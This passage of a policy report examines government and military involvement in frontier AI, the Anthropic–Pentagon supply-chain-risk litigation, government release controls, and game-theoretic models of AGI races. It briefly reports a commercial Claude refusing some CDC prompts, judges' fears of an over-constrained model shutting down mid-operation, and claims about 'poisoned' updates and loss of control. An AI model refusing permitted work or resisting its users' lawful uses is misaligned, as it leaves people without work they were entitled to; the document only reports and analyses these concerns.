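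If a developer seeks revenue so that it can influence rules for the better, it should support rules that would cost it money, even when a bill is close to passing. In a letter after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger requirements, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics behind the report card reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. Its lobbying for or against a binding version will show its position better than the letter does.

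The most direct test of how far the need for profit shapes these projects is whether anyone with the power to stop a release ever uses it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's board. If such a body never intervenes, it may have had no reason to, or it may be afraid to. Outsiders could tell which if these bodies published what management asked them to approve, what they changed and what they refused.

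## Are governments and armed forces pursuing AGI for strategic advantage?

Governments, like a developer's board and investors, can stop a release. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, although it owned no part of the company. Governments also buy frontier models for their armed forces, and the United States has punished a supplier that refused its terms. These actions don't prove that a state wants AGI to gain power over other states. A state could build AGI itself, buy it, steer the companies that build it, or merely plan for its arrival, which suggest very different degrees of ambition.

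### Military ties in 2020 and now

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found nine projects with military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Many of these grants went to American universities from agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm. A few connections involved tactical uses, which help soldiers with particular tasks. Baum's first survey had included a project inside Singapore's national defence research agency, but it became inactive when its leader left. Only three projects in 2020 were based in government. Two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the third was partly academic.

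The researchers found no large government AGI projects and no major military work on AGI for strategic purposes. From this they inferred that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for advantage over others, and they expected governments to matter mostly as regulators. They could have missed a secret programme, though one would be harder to hide today because of the data centres it would need.

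At least six of the eleven leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) have supplied AI to the US armed forces or allowed them to use it. The US government accuses some of the Chinese developers of helping China's military, and put Z.ai on a trade blacklist for this reason in January 2025. Z.ai disputed the accusation.

### A Manhattan Project on paper

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its first recommendation. Congress would use long-term contracts to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would do most of the building. The Defense Department would give these companies' supplies its highest priority rating, so that manufacturers filled those orders first.

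Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report gave little evidence of a Chinese crash programme. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. That connection doesn't make him wrong, but a commission proposing a project on this scale should have shown more of its evidence.

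President Trump made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project a year later, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The mission has a different stated goal, which is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI were among 24 organisations that agreed to take part.

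The Genesis Mission would not count as an AGI project under the strict rules of the 2020 survey, because its stated goal is scientific discovery. But an AI that could run most of the research process would come close to Amodei's "country of geniuses". For now the department relies heavily on private companies for general models, and its own advantage is its data and laboratories.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to plan for AGI, under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what rival states are doing, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems, including how people would override them. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.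 Such planning is weak evidence that the Pentagon is pursuing AGI, because armed forces plan for many things they neither want nor expect. It does show that Congress considers AGI plausible enough to have some of the Pentagon's most senior officials work on it.

### Does Beijing want AGI, or AI in every factory?

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and called for civilian and military research to support each other. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. An English-speaking reader could therefore take the statement as either a declaration of intent to build AGI or a routine endorsement of products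 like ChatGPT.

One reason to think Beijing wants AGI is that it backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a laboratory founded in 2020. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, has urged the government to give AGI the strategic status it once gave nuclear weapons and satellites. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, counting only large language models would understate China's effort.

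The opposite argument, that China is prioritising the use of existing AI over the pursuit of AGI, rests on the government's targets. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in areas from industry to public services. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that month that Silicon Valley was fixated on superhuman AI while China concentrated on using the technology it already had.

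The targets are better evidence than the slogans, because officials have to meet them. They support the view that wide use of AI is Beijing's main priority, but AGI could still be a second one. A government can put AI in factories while its companies work on AGI, as Alibaba and DeepSeek openly say they are doing. Leaders who were unsure whether AGI was close would have good reason to pursue both.

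The Chinese armed forces have taken an interest in commercial models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an old version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. In October 2025 it reported that the arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. It also reported that university researchers had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours, though speed in a research demonstration is weak evidence that the assessments were any good. These projects try to apply existing models, much as the Pentagon does, and do not amount to a military AGI programme.

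### Buying from the frontier

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed its largest early contracts for frontier AI, worth up to $200 million each, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The full $800 million would be about 1% of what Anthropic alone owes for computing power and infrastructure in a single year. That is enough for the Pentagon to use frontier models, but far too little to pay for their development.

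In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI, and Nextgov reported almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Most office uses of a chatbot give no strategic advantage, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also called for new models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If a company's next model were AGI, a military customer on those terms would have it within weeks, without having run an AGI project. The 2020 survey looked for projects, so it could not have identified this route.

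Developers had to relax their own rules before they could sell on this scale. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until the company deleted the phrase in January 2024. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Later that year, it agreed to help Anduril, a defence company, improve its anti-drone systems.

In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It did so under pressure from thousands of its employees, who protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security.

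Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but in November 2024, days after Reuters revealed the Chinese military tool, the company made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to allied governments. Meta could not take back a model that Chinese researchers had already downloaded, so the ban had mainly restrained the users most likely to comply with it.

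Rivalry with China and the hope of larger contracts probably both contributed to the three companies' rule changes. The argument that democracies should lead also let companies with humanitarian missions describe military work as part of the mission. Coercion does not explain the changes, since all three companies made them before the Pentagon began demanding unrestricted terms, and the money was too small to explain them.

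### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic was an early supplier to the armed forces. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the company's terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

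Amodei explained the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

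On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat its technology as essential to national security.

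Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He issued the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

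The government usually gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The label threatened Anthropic much more than losing its own Pentagon contract would have, because that contract was small relative to the company's revenue and many of its customers also worked for the Pentagon. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

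### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Different courts review designations under each law, so the company sued in both courts on 9 March. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and much of the outcome depended on that difference.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
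| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Cancels this designation; blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

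Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but in her view it could not punish a company for criticising it. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law that Congress wrote with hostile foreign actors in mind.

Lin also thought that the official reason was a pretext. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had publicly announced the decision. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. When Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, the government argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Meanwhile, other agencies were talking to Anthropic about its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency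 had reportedly begun using it. Lin could not see why they would do so if they feared sabotage.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 act (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They read the act as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever. Hegseth was therefore free to cut ties with Anthropic completely, without studying every contractor's use of Claude.

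Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two rulings are hard to reconcile on free speech. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals judges found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that the company's support for regulating AI played no part in the decision.

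Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the act covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

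On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

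### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits, which would hardly be workable for a commander in the middle of an attack.

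The appeals court was also worried about reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model would shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. A milder problem occurred in civilian use in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix it. No one suggested that Anthropic had caused the refusals deliberately.

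This danger is real, but it is not unique to Anthropic. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can predict exactly when they will refuse. That is a good reason to test each new version and keep a second supplier ready. To justify excluding one company, the Pentagon also needs its argument about trust, which is that a supplier that objects to certain uses has a motive to train its next model to resist them. Anthropic can reply that a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections in advance and offer to help with its own replacement.

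The unpredictability of models also supports Anthropic's position. A model that might stop working in battle might also pick the wrong target, which was the company's reason for refusing to let it kill without human control. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a supplier write the rules. That reply greatly narrows the practical disagreement. It also makes the Pentagon's refusal to put those limits in a contract harder to understand, unless it expected its interests to change or cared mainly about the precedent.

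Anthropic's position is strongest on the punishment. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* remarks on the Pentagon's choice not to wind down the relationship in the ordinary way. Anthropic's position is weaker when it claims to know better than elected officials which lawful uses are acceptable. Its best defence of that claim is that surveillance law is out of date, but outdated laws are usually left to Congress to change. Until Congress does so, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit in force, and it lasts only until the government finds another supplier.

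### What the rivals accepted

The government found other suppliers quickly. xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI made a deal within hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had found a better way to protect them. Its contract allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, but referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and its engineers would stay involved. Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater". After wider criticism, OpenAI added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought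 from companies. Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The added clause is close to one of the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop. If the Pentagon could accept it from OpenAI within days, the content of the limit was probably not the main obstacle. Who would enforce it and how publicly the two companies had argued may have mattered more. OpenAI conceded more on weapons than Anthropic would, because its restriction applies only where law or policy already requires human control.

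Google followed in April 2026 with a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. The contract states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Such statements record what both sides intend, but the government judges whether it has kept to them. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic because they disagreed with its punishment, and perhaps also with their own companies' willingness to step in.

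Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes early use of frontier models tuned for military work. Tuning a company's model goes further than buying a standard product, though the company still does the expensive training. Anthropic's refusals kept Claude, but not frontier AI in general, out of two uses.

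### Control over what companies release

In the same months, the US government began to steer developers more directly. Constantin notes that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. The rule applies to every supplier and addresses the appeals court's worry about sudden failures. But a developer that found a dangerous flaw might have to wait for permission to fix it.

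On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Developers in India lost access overnight. The models returned on 1 July. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and had explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Companies are unlikely to treat a government request as optional after seeing a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks.

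China has had formal controls on model releases for longer than the United States. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and, in many cases, pass a security assessment that covers political content. Those rules mostly govern the content that models may produce for Chinese citizens, while the American measures focus more on what the most capable models can do and who can use them.

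Early access could serve safety or strategic advantage. Officials might spend the 30 days checking whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers. Intelligence agencies might instead use that time to exploit its abilities before anyone else has them. Outsiders could tell the difference if they knew which agencies received the models and what they did with them, but The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration had refused to release information about the framework.

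## Why would different goals make a race more dangerous?

A project that fears a rival's success has a reason to cut its own testing short, even if it would prefer to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that being first matters enormously, and work out how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Several later researchers have extended the model.

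### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. It also chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the safety of that AI, which works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

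In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ, its capability lead. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and would succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. The second team therefore overtakes if

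s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

meaning Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can take precautions of only 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 0.7. If e is 0.5, it can take precautions of 0.6, which lowers the probability to 0.4. If e is 0.3, it can take full precautions and there is no risk. The teams' skills are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes only from how much they would mind losing.

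Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same level of enmity, but only the second team's enmity matters in this calculation. A leader with no ill will towards anyone still has to cut its precautions if the team behind it would hate to lose.

The size of the lead will vary, so the model draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With two teams and µ = 1, narrow leads are more likely than wide ones (a lead of Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ)). Averaging the risk over every lead too small for full safety gives

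∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = e − e²/3

This is about 0.67 at e = 1, 0.42 at e = 0.5 and 0.19 at e = 0.2.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for any number of teams, and for teams that know less. In one version, each team knows only its own capability. In another, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this version is close to real AI research, where people know their resources but not how hard the problem is. The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas, with µ = 1.

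| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Every race in the table is at least as dangerous with more teams. When teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the only two in a smaller race. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case outside the table's range, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

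The three researchers were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it takes fewer risks. Once each team knows its own capability, whether it is safer to keep that knowledge private or share it depends on the race. In the table, sharing is at least as safe. But if capability counts for twice as much (µ = 2), two teams with maximum enmity have a 42% chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities and a 33% chance when each knows only its own.

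### What different goals do to enmity

A project's goals affect the model only through enmity, e. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, name two sources of enmity. One is existing hostility. They presume, for example, that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. The other is how much the winner gains. States are unlikely to take great risks to build the next fighter jet first, even against a bitter enemy, because losing that race would do them little harm. AGI could give the winner a great deal of power, so even moderate hostility might produce high enmity.

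Nobody has measured enmity between AGI projects. The values below are rough judgements about how each goal would affect it.

| Goal | What a rival's safe win would mean | Likely enmity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit, for people who also value their own lives | Lost money, but a share in the benefits | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Profit, for a company that counts nothing else | Perhaps the end of the business | Up to 1 |
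| Military advantage | Weakness against an enemy, or help from an ally | 0.5 to 1 against an enemy; near 0 with an ally |
| Humanitarian, with a rival that shares the goal | Much the same benefits | 0 to 0.1 |
| Humanitarian, with a rival that might misuse AGI | Oppression, or benefits for only a few | 0.5 to 1 |
| Knowledge | A discovery by somebody else | Near 0 if the rival publishes it |

Profit is the hardest goal to classify, because investors and companies may weigh a disaster differently. An investor who loses money to a rival is still alive and can use any medicines the rival invents. A company that considers only its own profits may see little difference between bankruptcy and a disaster, since either would end them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and note that firms would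 find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to society. A greedy person may therefore be less dangerous in a race than a company that considers only its profits.

Military goals tend to produce high enmity because a gain in one state's power often weakens another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

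In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that shared goals might prevent a dangerous race, because humanitarian projects would have low enmity toward each other. The model supports this as long as the projects believe each other. But a humanitarian project can also have high enmity, as Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies shows. In his view, it would be terrible if an authoritarian government built AGI, even safely, and the more a project cares about humanity, the more it will want to prevent that.

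### Distrust can replace enmity

In the model, every team judges its rivals' safety correctly, but real projects have to guess. A small extension that is not in the original paper can account for this.

Suppose the second team believes that the leader's methods or motives are worse than they appear. When the leader takes precautions s, the second team expects it to succeed with probability s(1 − d), where d is distrust, from 0 (none) to 1 (certainty of disaster). The second team still trusts itself. It now overtakes if

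s − Δ > s(1 − d)(1 − e)

so the leader has to choose

s = min(1, Δ/E), where E = d + e − de

E replaces e, so distrust has the same effect as enmity. Suppose a second team has no enmity (e = 0) but thinks the leader is half as safe as it appears (d = 0.5). If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it has to cut its precautions to 0.6, just as it would against a team with enmity of 0.5 and no distrust. If the second team has both (e = 0.5 and d = 0.5), E rises to 0.75 and the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.4.

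If the distrust is mistaken, it creates a 40% chance of disaster where there would have been none. If it is correct, pressure from the challenger still lowers the leader's chance of success from 50% to 30%, because the leader takes precautions of only 0.6, and these are half as effective as they seem. A challenger whose suspicions are correct improves the outcome only if it wins or persuades the leader to use better methods.

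The original model gives a similar result when each of two teams knows only its own capability. With µ = 1, the risk falls to about one in three, not to zero, as enmity approaches zero. The weakest teams cut corners to have any chance of winning. A slightly stronger team that took full precautions would lose to these less careful ones, so it cuts corners too, and so does a team slightly stronger than that. This result depends on the highest score always winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, where luck also plays a part, the risk falls to zero as enmity does.

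Fudenberg and Koh study distrust more directly in another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each would prefer to stop if the other did, but suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever.

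Hassabis and Amodei described this problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis said "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but thought it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By their own account, neither leader was racing because he would hate to see the other succeed, though such statements are easy to make.

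Some experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to their rivals more than to the danger itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game about developing AI. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices immediately paid more but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

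The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was more robust, but both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. In the game, the setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AGI disaster would hurt everyone.

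### Why OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence began

Four of the leading developers began at least partly because their founders distrusted an earlier project. The evidence for this is best in OpenAI's case, because some of it comes from private emails that later became court exhibits.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". When OpenAI launched that December, it said publicly that there should be a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

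Musk described a more personal reason in testimony quoted by Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). He recalled asking Larry Page, one of Google's founders, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. According to Musk, Page said "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", and their talks helped to motivate OpenAI's creation. This is one side's memory of an old conversation. If it is accurate, the two men disagreed about how bad human extinction would be, which is a more basic difference than enmity between teams. In the race model, every team values a disaster at 0. Someone who saw AI's survival as a consolation for human extinction would value that disaster above 0, and would have less reason to take precautions even without a rival.

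Within two years, OpenAI's founders were suspicious of each other. In 2017 they discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Altman testified that Musk at first demanded a 90% stake, according to the German broadcaster DW. In an email to Musk that September, Brockman and Sutskever said they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, and so thought it was a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also told Altman that they did not fully understand his motives. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The Verge (2026) describes an email, also an exhibit, in which he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind".

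Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. In a friendly announcement, OpenAI said that Amodei and his colleagues expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic now sells products on a very large scale, so that expectation did not hold. Amodei has since described a disagreement about trust. In a 2025 interview he said that a company's leaders must have sincere motives, and that people who work for insincere leaders are contributing to something bad. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

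In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. In April he said publicly that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that he would offer an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. He may have sincerely wanted everyone to pause and prepared to compete in case they didn't, but rivals had an obvious reason to doubt him.

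OpenAI's lawyer gave a less flattering explanation in court, claiming that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). The verdict in May 2026 didn't settle which account was right. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

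Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had written a long memo to OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But when he left, he wrote publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. Farewell messages are often polite, and he wrote the memo while trying to remove Altman, so neither reliably shows why he started a new company. His wish to work without commercial pressure may have mattered as much as his distrust of Altman.

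Ambition would explain much of this history too. Founders who want to run their own company have a reason to find fault with the old one, and all four companies made or were likely to make their founders richer or more powerful. Altman's 2015 email is the hardest evidence to dismiss because he wrote it in private, before there was a company to defend. It also shows that a new race can start with little enmity, since he said only that it would be better for somebody other than Google to succeed, not that Google's success would be a disaster.

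### "Better us than them"

All four companies can defend their existence with the same argument: somebody is going to build AGI, and our project would build it more safely or use it better than the others would, so we should try to build it first.

The conclusion follows only if the newcomer improves the odds of success at least as much as its arrival worsens them by making the other projects less careful. Suppose the existing developers would succeed 60% of the time, and a newcomer with a one in five chance of winning the race would succeed 90% of the time if it won. If its arrival changes nothing else, the overall chance of success rises to 66%. But if the added competition lowers the others' chance of success by more than 7.5 percentage points, everyone is worse off, even though the newcomer was right about being safer.

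Whether real competitors react this strongly is an open question. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that they could, since increasing the number of teams from two to five at e = 0.5 raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.67. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a tipping point. Above it, they still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue without relying on one model that people overestimate the gains from winning, and that a project which races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

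Defenders can answer that a careful newcomer may also make others safer by publishing research or setting an example, as Anthropic hopes to do with its "race to the top". This argument is stronger for a project that shares its safety work and stays behind the leaders than for one that pushes the frontier forward, but commercial pressure makes it hard to keep sharing that work and stay behind.

Projects are also poor judges of whether they would be safer. They know their own intentions but mostly see their rivals' mistakes and advertising. In 2015 OpenAI's founders thought they would be better guardians of AGI than Google, and within a decade the founders of three new companies were trying to do better than OpenAI. They can't all have been the safest choice, but under the argument each of them should act the same way.

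### What later models change

Later researchers have kept the conflict between speed and safety but changed other parts of the model. Enmity is still dangerous in their versions, but some other results reverse.

In the original model, teams act once and a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and choose when to deploy a technology. The state that is behind waits until it catches up if hostility is moderate or it is not very capable. If hostility is high and the gap is modest, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state no longer has to gamble to have a chance.

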